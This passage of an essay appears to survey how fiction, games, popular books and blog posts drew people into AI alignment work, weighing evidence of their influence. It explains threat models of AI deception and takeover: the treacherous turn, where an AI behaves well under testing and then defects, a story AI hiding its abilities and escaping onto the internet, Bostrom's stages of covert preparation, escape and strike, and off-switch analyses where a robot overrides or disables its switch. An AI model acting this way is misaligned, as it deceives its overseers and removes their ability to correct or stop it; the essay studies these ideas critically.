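Prasad's experience in India suggests that the story is hard to promote. His Manifund proposal, *Distribute HPMOR*, aimed for at least 500 copies. He printed 196, for about $1,300, and gave roughly half to students at two technical institutes in Delhi after a talk on the risks of advanced AI. Fewer people asked for copies than he had expected, and hardly anyone spread the word. In his final report, Prasad wrote that the few who loved the story "loved it a lot", but that the approach didn't scale easily.

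He did better at conferences and elite universities, where people were already close to being interested, but those people were also the most likely to have entered the field without the book. For a quicker route into alignment, he recommended *Superintelligence* or *The Alignment Problem* instead.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, decided against funding the Indian copies. He agreed that a surprising number of people arrive through the story, but an earlier attempt to spend charity money on printing it had angered many people, and he didn't want them angry with him.

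### Universal Paperclips

Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017) is a free browser game with almost no graphics in which the player takes the role of Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. The idea had already reached the general press, and Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) opens with Bostrom explaining it over Skype.

At first the player clicks a button to make one paperclip at a time, sells the clips, and uses the money to buy wire, advertising and machines that make clips automatically. After a couple of thousand clips, a new resource called trust appears. Each unit of trust lets the player add one processor or one unit of memory. Processors produce "operations" faster, and memory lets the player store more of them. The player spends operations on better machines and marketing. So a player who wants only clips soon learns to seek computing power, and therefore trust.

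The machine's human supervisors grant more trust when total output passes 3,000 clips, then 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on. The gaps keep widening, so the player has to find other sources of trust. Curing cancer earns some, and curing baldness earns more. The player can also give the supervisors money. Completing a project called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", named after the proposal that Yudkowsky hid in his magic mirror, earns one unit of trust.

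With 100 units of trust, the player can release hypnotic drones. Lantz never shows what happens to the humans. The price of clips, public demand and the bank balance disappear from the screen because no customers are left.

In the second stage the player builds drones that gather matter and turn it into wire, factories that turn the wire into clips, and solar farms to power them all. The supply of matter is six octillion grams, about the mass of the Earth. The drones can also do computing, and the player decides how to divide their time between that and working.

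When the Earth's matter runs out, the player launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. Copying errors sometimes make probes' goals drift away from paperclips, and the player has to fight those probes. At the end, with no matter left in the universe, the player can dismantle the probes, the factories and the machine's own processors and memory to make the last few clips.

Bostrom could only argue that an agent with a harmless goal would seek resources and influence, whereas players of the game do so themselves. Most probably don't start out intending to end human life, but by the time they press the button that does so, they have usually been looking forward to it for an hour or more, because it is plainly the best way to make more clips. They also see why good behaviour in the early stages would be poor evidence of a good goal. Until players release the drones, the supervisors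 see a machine that cures diseases and asks for a little more memory, and a machine that really cared about them would look the same.

The game is a vivid illustration of instrumental convergence but weak evidence for it. Lantz decided which buttons to offer, and none of them lets the player stop at a million clips or leave the humans alone. People also like making a number go up in games. A player learns what an agent that cares about one thing would do, but not whether anyone would ever build such an agent.

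Training is almost entirely missing from the game. The machine has an exact, complete goal from the first click, and players never see how it got there. In practice, developers reward a neural network for good outputs over a very large number of examples and then try to work out what it has learned. Outer and inner misalignment both arise during that process, so the game can't illustrate either. Goals change only through copying errors in space, long after the people who might have noticed are gone. Nobody tries to correct the machine or switch it off, so corrigibility never comes up. The drones also take over the world in a single step, and the game doesn't explain how.

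### Two stories with the argument in the plot

*Friendship is Optimal* (2012), written under the name Iceman, is fan fiction set in the world of the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. A games company builds an AI to run an online world and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values "through friendship and ponies". The AI concludes that the best way to do this is to scan people's brains and move them into the simulation. Its designer has forbidden it to do this without consent, so it becomes extremely good at getting people to consent. The people who move in are mostly happy, which makes the story more unsettling than the paperclip version. The designer's goal was close to a good one, and the horror comes from the part she got slightly wrong and from a rule the AI obeys to the letter.

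Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, filled the gap that Lantz had left with his short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). It begins with a researcher starting an ordinary training run at a large technology company. The resulting model was trained on a great deal of internet text, including stories about paperclip maximizers. While trying to work out what kind of agent it is and what will earn it reward, it considers that it might be a paperclip maximizer and acts accordingly. It then escapes, copies itself and acquires computing power. Branwen links many of the steps to published machine-learning research or known security flaws. A sceptical reader can check whether each step is possible, but the chance that all of them would happen in a row is much harder to judge.

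The only evidence that the game or either story brought researchers into alignment is that people mention them fondly. No published survey seems to have counted people who entered through any of them. The EA Survey would probably miss such people because it asks how respondents first heard of effective altruism, which they would not have learned about from a game about paperclips. The two stories also circulated largely among LessWrong readers, most of whom already knew the argument. Branwen's story is the most likely to have changed a working machine-learning researcher's mind because it has the most technical detail, but that detail would put off most newcomers to the subject.

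## Superintelligence and the popular books after it

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Khatchadourian (2015) reported in the New Yorker profile *The Doomsday Invention* that Bostrom had been writing a broad book on existential risks. He came to find the chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology less compelling while the one on AI kept growing, and he eventually pasted it into its own file. Bostrom had set out the book's two theses about machine goals in his 2012 paper. The book added an account of how a machine might gain power and why the obvious safeguards might fail.

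### How one machine could end up in control

The summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* page (2014) compares people with gorillas. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and our fate might come to depend on a machine in the same way, but we get to make the first move. Bostrom opens the book with an unfinished fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to protect them. They go looking for an egg and put off studying how to tame an owl until they have one.

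The philosopher John Danaher set out the central argument as numbered premises in *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2014), his blog. In slightly simplified form, they run:

1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it shape the future of all life that began on Earth.
2. By the orthogonality thesis, its goal may have nothing to do with human welfare.
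3. By the instrumental convergence thesis, it would probably seek more and more resources anyway.
4. People consist of useful matter and depend on many other resources to survive.
5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

The conclusion is about what could happen. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map for a university seminar in Karlsruhe, states the book's main thesis in similarly cautious terms. It describes an intelligence explosion as no more than a serious possibility, and catastrophe as "a plausible default outcome" of one.

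An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability that begins when a machine becomes good at improving itself. The first premise depends heavily on this rapid rise, because a project that improves slowly would probably have rivals close behind. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as "optimization power" (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the next improvement is). Human developers supply the effort at first. Past a crossover point, the machine supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next.

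If effort then grows in proportion to the machine's ability, the pace of progress depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it cancels out the growing effort and progress is steady. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down.

*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, lists three doubts about this part of the book. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that AI research might hit a wall of growing complexity, which would mean that recalcitrance rises fast. He suggested that the same wall might explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, aren't superintelligent. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. The economist Robin Hanson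 argued that intelligence is a collection of many useful mental modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world.

Brundage thought the book hardly settled the question, partly because AI researchers had no agreed account of what intelligence is. Hanson's objection weakens the first premise most. If he is right, there would be many machines, but the other premises would still apply to each, so people would face several powerful systems whose goals might be wrong.

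### Perverse instantiation

Bostrom argued that even a kind-sounding goal from the programmers can have terrible solutions. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its exact goal by a method its programmers would never have wanted. A machine with the goal of making people smile, for example, could reliably do so by paralysing their facial muscles in a permanent grin. Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, pointed out that people overlook such methods because human biases and filters screen them out, and a machine may lack those filters.

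Grace ran a weekly reading group on the book on LessWrong. Its session on these failures, *Superintelligence 12*, addressed the most natural objection, that a machine that clever would surely know what its programmers meant. It would know, but its goal would still be to produce smiles, because nobody gave it the goal of doing what they meant. Similarly, a tax adviser can understand what a law was for while looking for a way around it.

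Giving a machine a modest goal doesn't obviously make it safe. A machine whose goal is to make just ten paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made ten. It can always raise its confidence a little by building better sensors and counting again, so it has a reason to continue. Bostrom called the result infrastructure profusion, because the machine turns more and more of the world into equipment for a trivial purpose.

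One member of the reading group proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. He argued that anyone able to specify paperclips should be able to specify the rest. But paperclips are much easier to define than disturbance, since even a harmless machine uses wire and electricity and changes what people do next. Another member cited the economist Herbert Simon's view that people never optimise and instead settle for solutions that are good enough, and he expected any sensible design to do the same. Someone replied that evolution had made human minds messy, but that a programmer writing a mind from scratch could give it one goal. Both may be right, in which case the danger depends on which kind of machine people build, and the book's argument doesn't establish which that will be.

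The psychologist Steven Pinker thought that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. He wrote that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. Bostrom would agree, since this is close to his own orthogonality thesis. But Pinker leaves out instrumental convergence, which gives a machine a reason to take over even if it has no wish to dominate.

### The treacherous turn

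Testing is the other obvious safeguard. In an excerpt from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagined decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame the software's poor judgement, engineers make it smarter, and accidents fall. Everyone concludes from good data that smarter machines are safer. Then a team tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. Its behaviour improves as its abilities grow, and the team lets it out.

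In Bostrom's story, trusting a sandbox test ends in disaster. An AI with a bad goal has every reason to cooperate while people can still stop it, and none once they can't. Bostrom called this change a treacherous turn. The test fails because good and bad machines both pass. If a friendly AI and a scheming one would each behave well in the sandbox 99% of the time, passing doesn't change the odds that an AI is friendly. Hermione made the same mistake in *Methods of Rationality* by trying only sets of numbers that couldn't prove her wrong.

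Bostrom suggested that an AI might let its makers shut it down, or even malfunction in an interesting, reassuring way, if it expected them to learn the wrong lesson and trust a successor with similar goals. An AI could also become dangerous without having planned to from the start. If its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, it may begin by giving helpful answers and earning money, because those are the only methods it has. Later, with the same goal, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would do the job better.

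Danaher thought this reply had a serious drawback. If good behaviour is compatible with hidden hostility, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn, and we might already have built a dangerous AI that is waiting to act. He expected Bostrom, who reasons in probabilities, to lower his estimate of the danger as reassuring evidence accumulated, but he couldn't find that qualification in the chapter. The drawback is less serious than it looks, because only a system that can recognise a test and plan around it could behave this way. Researchers can gather evidence about whether a given system has those abilities, even if they can't learn its goal from its behaviour.

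### Why a dense book reached technical readers

*Superintelligence* was a best-seller, though Khatchadourian called it "a dense meditation" and found parts of it too speculative to take seriously. He didn't think Bostrom had set out to be very original. Bostrom's contribution was to apply the discipline of analytic philosophy to ideas that had developed on the margins of academia.

Before 2014, according to Brundage, someone curious about long-term AI risk had to make do with conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists. *Superintelligence* defined its terms and stated its claims clearly enough for a sceptic to attack them one at a time, which probably mattered a good deal to readers with technical training. Bostrom also wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, adding in an endnote that he didn't know which ones. In an interview, *Letter from Utopia*,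 he talked about writing for an earlier version of himself, which may explain why the book suited people who like to follow a long argument.

*Superintelligence* also came out at a good time. A few years earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss such questions, and most were sceptical. One of the organisers recalled the mood as interested but sure that "it's not going to happen". Deep learning then produced results in vision and speech that surprised people in the field. In January 2015, six months after the book appeared, a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants on AI safety. Academics applied for the money, and a reader whom Bostrom convinced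 in 2015 could do the same. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the book from that of the money and of deep learning.

Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni conceded that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, and he thought much of the disagreement was about time scale. Brundage answered such critics by arguing that Bostrom's case doesn't depend on AI being close, because if making it safe is hard enough, the work should start decades ahead.

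Brundage complained that the later chapters offered few concrete suggestions, so a machine-learning student could finish the book worried but with no idea what to work on. Some of Bostrom's proposals were also odd, such as his suggestion that people defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs would be more likely than ours to be true. A blog post, *Book Review* (2026), recommends "trust but verify" instead, and considers how easily a time-travelling scientist could have persuaded people in the early 1700s to abandon phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things. Stuart Russell proposed nearly the reverse of Bostrom's idea, since he wanted machines that defer to people.

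### Human Compatible

Russell was among Bostrom's most vocal supporters in AI. His *Human Compatible* (2019) traces the problem to how computer scientists define their subject. They give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective, so any mistake in the objective leads to a mistake in what the machine does.

Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for, so his food turned to gold too. In his talk slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2019) paired Midas with a 1960 warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Russell thinks we can't be sure, and that engineers should stop relying on such certainty.

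Russell used an even simpler example for the off switch. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This makes Bostrom's point about self-preservation without superintelligence or paperclips, so it is easier to present to engineers.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell summarised the book's remedy as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. These principles are meant to give the machine a reason to ask, watch and accept correction, because it is uncertain what people want.

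The third principle is the hardest to apply. An essay on the book, *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, says Netflix already follows the principles quite well, since its suggestions adapt when a viewer's taste changes. But in the notes to its interview with Russell, 80,000 Hours used a system that maximises viewing time as an example of the Midas problem. Both kinds of system learn from what people watch. What someone watches at two in the morning is evidence about their preferences, but a machine that assumes it shows exactly what they want will learn the wrong thing. Quanta Magazine (2020) similarly wrote that the approach depends on robots understanding what people truly prefer, but it also described early successes. Robots had learned people's wishes from imperfect demonstrations, and self-driving cars at four-way stops had begun, without being taught to, backing up slightly to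 let human drivers know they could go first.

Russell's research programme was under way well before *Human Compatible*. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave him over $5.5 million for a new centre in Berkeley, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*. So a student who liked the book could look up the papers behind it and work on the same problems, which was much harder with *Superintelligence*. One EA Forum reader, in *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, described *Human Compatible* as both a book about AI for social scientists and a book about social science for AI engineers.

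### The off-switch game

The best-known of those papers, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, turns the coffee example into a mathematical game between one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action, and only the human knows what it is worth to her. The robot's goal is to get the best result for her, and it has three options. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait, leaving her free to press the off switch.

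Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. If it acts at once, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, the same as if it switches itself off. If it waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −10, so the robot expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone, even though it places no value on obedience.

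The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human chooses rationally, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision carries information. Lightning could also shut the robot down, but it strikes good and bad plans alike, so the robot gains nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. In a later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), chance picks the action's value at the start and only the human sees the result,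 which makes clear that the robot pays attention to her because she knows something it doesn't.

All of this assumes that the human chooses well. Suppose she makes the right decision with probability q, whatever the stakes, and the robot believes with probability p that the action is worth +10 rather than −10. Waiting is then worth 10(p + q − 1) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), so for a robot that leans towards acting, waiting is better only if q is greater than p. A robot that is 90% sure will therefore override a person it expects to be right 85% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off. They gave the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

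Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because it would always defer and be of little use, and the loss in value grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. The game also happens only once, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, as the paper acknowledges, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide.

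I think the biggest assumption comes earlier still, in the robot's goal.

The theorem assumes that the robot wants whatever is best for the human and is unsure only about what that is. Getting a real system to have that goal is a large part of the alignment problem, and the theorem doesn't explain how to do it. It does show that an agent, unlike the coffee robot, can pursue a goal wholeheartedly and still have a reason to accept correction.

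### Christian, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) begins much closer to the daily work of machine learning. Christian, a science writer, spends a good deal of the book on systems that had already gone wrong. One is a neural network that learned to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated people with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger.

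Later chapters explain reinforcement learning, imitation learning, and the research on uncertainty that Russell's group took up. The book gives technical readers open problems and the names of people working on them. That may be why the paid researchers in Filan's survey were more willing to recommend it to newcomers than *Superintelligence*.

In 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues tried to design an agent that would let people switch it off without otherwise changing its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarised the result as, at best, a robot that doesn't care whether it disables the switch or turns itself off. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so the systems end up with preferences nobody chose. They said a superintelligence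 with such preferences would kill everyone, and called for an international halt to its development.

Christian's stories suggest that careful people can find a fault and fix it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that method fails with a superintelligence, because there would be no chance to correct the first serious mistake. A technical reader who accepts their account of training but doubts their certainty may still see that account as a reason to work on training.

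### Evidence that the books brought people in

The evidence for *Superintelligence* is the strongest of the four, but still thin. Bostrom's writing did well in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, but Rose counted all of his works together, so some of the credit belongs to his papers on existential risk, and the book's share is unknown. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, has a separate entry on the same list, so his overall influence was probably larger than the entry for his works suggests.

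The survey doesn't allow a fair comparison of the books. Rose thought most of the effects it recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, before the other three came out.

Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen asked what convinces people who already know machine learning to take AI safety seriously. She used the AGI Safety Fundamentals course's Slack workspace to find participants who had a background in the field before they became interested in AI safety. Three such people answered. They had first heard of AI safety from different places, including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three named *Superintelligence* as a deep influence.

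Another person Hyvärinen had contacted later pointed out that they themselves hadn't mentioned *Superintelligence*. She explained that she had left them out because they seemed to have become interested in AI safety before taking up machine learning. They had in fact done a little academic AI beforehand, and had read the book and liked it. She offered to count them as a fourth person who named the book or, if it hadn't really influenced them, to change the result to three out of four. A fifth person never replied. She called the sample very anecdotal, and the result depends on how a machine-learning background is defined.

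The three answers are more useful for describing the book's effect. These people had all heard about the problem elsewhere before reading the book. If their memories are right, *Superintelligence* turned their awareness into concern, which a long book is better suited to do than a short video. When Hyvärinen asked the same Slack for accounts of how other people with data science or machine-learning backgrounds had come to AI safety, the suggestions included a post by Yudkowsky and Russell's interview on Sam Harris's podcast.

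## Wait But Why's illustrated posts on superintelligence

In January 2015, six months after *Superintelligence* came out, Tim Urban brought Bostrom's argument to a wide audience in two posts on Wait But Why, his blog of long, jokey essays and stick-figure drawings. The first post had 22,000 shares on social media by the time the second appeared. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, the blog's fans included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

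Urban came to the subject as an outsider. He had thought evil robots were something from films, and he couldn't see why anyone would build a dangerous machine or why people couldn't just unplug it. He raised these doubts in the posts before answering them. An expert who no longer had them might have forgotten to mention them.

### A time machine and a staircase

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) began with a time traveller who brings a man from 1750 to the present day. Urban thought the shock might kill him. To shock someone else as badly, the man from 1750 would have to fetch a hunter-gatherer from about 12,000 BC, because a visitor from 1500 would be surprised by 1750 but would survive it. The hunter-gatherer would in turn have to go back more than 100,000 years, to people without fire or language. Urban called each of these jumps a Die Progress Unit.

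The joke illustrates what the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. More advanced societies progress faster because they have more knowledge and better tools, so each unit takes less time than the last. Urban concluded that the next unit might take only a couple of decades. Although the unit is easy to remember, it can't be measured, and faster progress in general doesn't show that human-level AI is near.

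Urban used Kurzweil's figures on computing power. Kurzweil estimated that the brain does about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. In 2015, $1,000 bought about a thousandth of that, up from a millionth in 2005 and a billionth in 1995, so Urban expected it to buy the whole amount by 2025. He also cited Moore's law as a doubling of computing power every two years, but that is slower than the trend in these figures. It multiplies power by only 32 in a decade and would take about 20 years to close a thousandfold gap.

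In the second post (2015), Urban explained how much more intelligent than people a machine might become. He drew animals on a staircase, with humans a little above chimpanzees and many empty steps above the humans. He argued that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster would still lack the abilities needed to assemble an intricate model with custom tools. A chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper but can't understand that anyone built it. Urban suggested that we would be in the same position with a machine just two steps above us.

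The drawing quickly corrects a common picture of intelligence as a scale that ends with Einstein. But readers may also think that someone has measured the steps, although Urban admitted in a footnote that he had placed the animals by rough guess. Even a very clever machine might not surpass us in every field by as much as we surpass chimpanzees. For example, better reasoning can improve a weather forecast only so far, because small measurement errors grow quickly.

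Urban also concluded from the staircase that nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, then spent much of the post describing what one would do. The claims are compatible, though he didn't explain why. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Similarly, instrumental convergence is a claim about what a machine would need, not how it would get it.

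### The balance beam

Urban's main image for the stakes was a balance beam that every species walks along until it falls off. About 99.9% of species so far have fallen off on the extinction side. Bostrom calls extinction an attractor state, meaning species tend to end up there and never come back. He thinks species immortality is another attractor state, on the other side of the beam, but no species has yet been intelligent enough to reach it. A superintelligence would probably knock us off one side or the other.

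Urban used the beam to put two very different thinkers in one post. The hopeful side comes from Kurzweil, who predicted tiny robots in the bloodstream that reverse ageing, human-level AI by 2029 and a transformed world by 2045. The dangerous side comes from Bostrom, including his fable of the sparrows and the owl, his claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence, and his argument that the first superintelligent machine could suppress its rivals. Because Bostrom was unsure about dates and Kurzweil wasn't very worried, a reader who finished the post thinking that superintelligence was both close and very dangerous had combined Kurzweil's timetable with Bostrom's fears.

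Urban reported that even critics who scoffed at Kurzweil's dates thought his predictions were possible. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied that Urban had been listening mostly to futurists, and that most AI scientists would probably say such things obviously couldn't happen. *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists his corrections and is the most thorough response to the posts.

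Near the end, Urban called for extreme caution, then admitted that he wanted to hurry because he would hate to die just before someone cured death. The joke also explains why a person who accepts the danger might still want to build superintelligence.

### Turry

The best-known part of the posts is a story Urban wrote. A 15-person startup called Robotica is developing Turry, an AI with a mechanical arm that writes notes by hand. It practises one note, "We love our customers", signed with the company's name. After each attempt it photographs the note, compares the photo with thousands of handwriting samples and gets a rating of GOOD or BAD. The engineers have programmed it to write and test as many notes as it can and to keep improving.

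The engineers ask Turry what would help, and it asks for more examples of casual English. The company forbids connecting a self-learning AI to the internet, but its competitors are close behind, so the engineers connect Turry for an hour. A month later, everyone on Earth dies within a day. Turry covers the planet with mile-high stacks of the same friendly note and sends out probes to write more of them elsewhere.

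Urban waited until the story was over to answer the questions a reader would have, mostly with ideas from Bostrom. Killing people helped Turry write notes, because they could have switched it off or changed its goal, and because their bodies were a source of atoms. By the time it asked for casual English, it was already superintelligent and hiding it. Urban also gave Bostrom's names for the stages: covert preparation, escape, strike and overt operation.

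Turry is close to the paperclip maximizer, but Urban set the story in an office. Readers see likeable people break a sensible rule for an ordinary commercial reason, which is easier to believe than a team that forgets to think. They also see that a machine can produce warm words all day without caring about anyone. The method of killing is the least convincing part. Turry tricks laboratories into making self-replicating nanobots, which spread across the planet and release poison gas. A sceptic who finds this absurd may reject the whole story, though the argument about goals doesn't depend on the nanobots.

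### The expert forecasts of 2015

The posts also included numbers, which probably helped readers take the drawings seriously. Most of the numbers came from a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked hundreds of people when they expected human-level machine intelligence.

| Whose forecast | What they forecast | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents (median) | 10% chance of human-level AI | 2022 |
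| The same respondents (median) | 50% chance | 2040 |
| The same respondents (median) | 90% chance | 2075 |
| The most-cited living AI scientists in the survey (median) | 50% chance | 2050 |
| Urban, working from the survey | Superintelligence | 2060 |

The 2050 figure is one of Muehlhauser's corrections. Urban had used the combined results, which included groups made up mostly of people who weren't AI scientists. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in any of these dates.

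Urban worked out the 2060 figure himself. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance within 30. Urban guessed that the same person would reach 50% at about 20 years, roughly where a straight line between the two answers would put it, and added those 20 years to 2040. Later in the post, he wrote that the median expert "put that moment at 2060", although the survey hadn't asked for that date.

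The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. The first date in the table to pass was 2022, but the respondents gave only a 10% chance of human-level AI by then, so its passing is weak evidence about their judgement. On average, they gave a 52% chance that human-level AI would turn out well and a 31% chance that it would turn out badly. In the 2026 survey that Sandle reported, more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so we can't compare them to measure how far opinion has moved, but a newcomer in 2026 is entering a much more urgent debate than Urban's readers did.

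### Which corrections mattered

Muehlhauser agreed with the posts in general and called some of his own points nit-picky. He noted that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, not 100 billion, and that it isn't the most complex object in the known universe, since an African elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons. Urban had also written that scientists could already emulate the brain of a tiny worm. Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." In Gizmodo's republished copy of the first post, the sentence now says that they have "not yet just recently" managed it. Someone seems to have added the correction without removing the error, and the next lines still treat the worm emulation as a success.

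Urban removed wording from the second post that Muehlhauser had mocked, which blamed people's disbelief on "something called cognitive biases". He also added a comment from Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined "gray goo" for runaway nanobots that eat all life on Earth. Drexler had emailed him that the scenario "belongs with the zombies". In 2017 a doctoral student in computational nanotechnology commented on Muehlhauser's reply that almost no one in the field expected advanced nanotechnology in the 2020s. He added that this should also delay Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, which relied on tiny robots showing how the brain works.

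None of these mistakes affects the argument that a capable machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous. Three others matter more.

In the first post, Urban imagined a machine going from the level of a four-year-old child to far beyond any human in at most two and a half hours. Muehlhauser pointed out that learning often requires waiting for an experiment to finish, however fast the learner thinks. He also noted that, as Urban's own second post showed, only a minority of the experts expected a very quick jump to superintelligence. If the jump takes years, people have more time to notice that something is wrong.

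Urban wrote that Turry started out as a friendly AI and later turned unfriendly. Muehlhauser explained that Turry was never friendly in the usual sense of the term and had merely been too weak to do harm. Urban said much the same later in the post, but readers who remember only his first description may expect testers to see a machine's goals change, when in Turry's case only its abilities changed.

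The third is Urban's claim that an AI's motivation is whatever its creators program it to be. Muehlhauser replied that most AI programs of the time had no overall goal. Apple's assistant Siri mostly followed a long list of rules, whereas a military drone received a destination and worked out its own route. He expected goals to become more important as systems became more autonomous. Even for systems that do pursue goals, the story is incomplete because it covers outer misalignment but not inner misalignment. Turry's ratings improve its handwriting, but its goal is set from the start, as in *Universal Paperclips*.

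Some of Muehlhauser's corrections made the outlook worse. Urban's chart had made many of the worried people he knew look too hopeful, since they were roughly 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Another researcher put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65% and thought the remaining risk was well worth trying to reduce.

### Evidence that the posts brought people in

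The best figure for the blog's influence comes from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. About half as many respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas through Wait But Why as through Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Eli Rose, who reported the results, was surprised that a general-interest blog did so well. But some of these respondents named Tim Urban's post on choosing a career, which links to 80,000 Hours, and Rose didn't publish separate figures for the career and AI posts.

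The AI posts appeared in the year when the survey's median respondent first encountered the ideas, so they probably earned a good part of the blog's credit. But not every respondent worked on AI, so the survey can't show how many of Urban's readers went into alignment.

People already in the field quickly recommended the posts. On the day the second post came out, one EA Forum member predicted that the two would be the standard popular introduction for several years. Guan (2015) called them "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a short notice for the Future of Life Institute. Under Muehlhauser's reply, a commenter named Rob Miles, very probably the video-maker, wrote that Urban's posts came much closer to getting it right than almost anything else he had seen for the same audience.

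The first post is also still in use. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, part of a more recent course on AI strategy, lists it as a resource on the intelligence explosion, and BlueDot has an audio version. So some people now come across the post only after signing up for a course, which means it can't have been what first drew them in.

### Stakes without a research plan

Urban gave his readers strong reasons to care but very little idea of what they could do. He called any human attempt to contain a superintelligence "laughable" and described building one that stays friendly as "hugely challenging, if not impossible". The best proposal he had found was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, and he was definitely not excited about trusting humanity's fate to it. He thought that enough smart people with enough foresight might still solve the problem, but he didn't describe any research question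 they could start on. He mentioned Musk's $10 million gift for safety work only in a footnote. The post ends with an invitation to discuss the subject and a long reading list, in which he calls *Superintelligence* the most rigorous book.

As with *Superintelligence*, a technical reader could easily finish the posts worried but unsure how to help. Muehlhauser's reply partly filled this gap with a story about Bruce, a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. Bruce says it can't be done, because nobody designed Windows to be that secure and he can't add security at the end. He succeeds only by adapting a system that other teams have spent decades building for security from the start.

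Muehlhauser believed that most early designs for human-level AI would be like Windows, so researchers should work out in advance what a reliably safe design would look like. In 2017 he added a note that this was contentious and that some people who had thought hard about the problem were more optimistic. Unlike Turry's story, Bruce's at least explains how research done decades early could matter.

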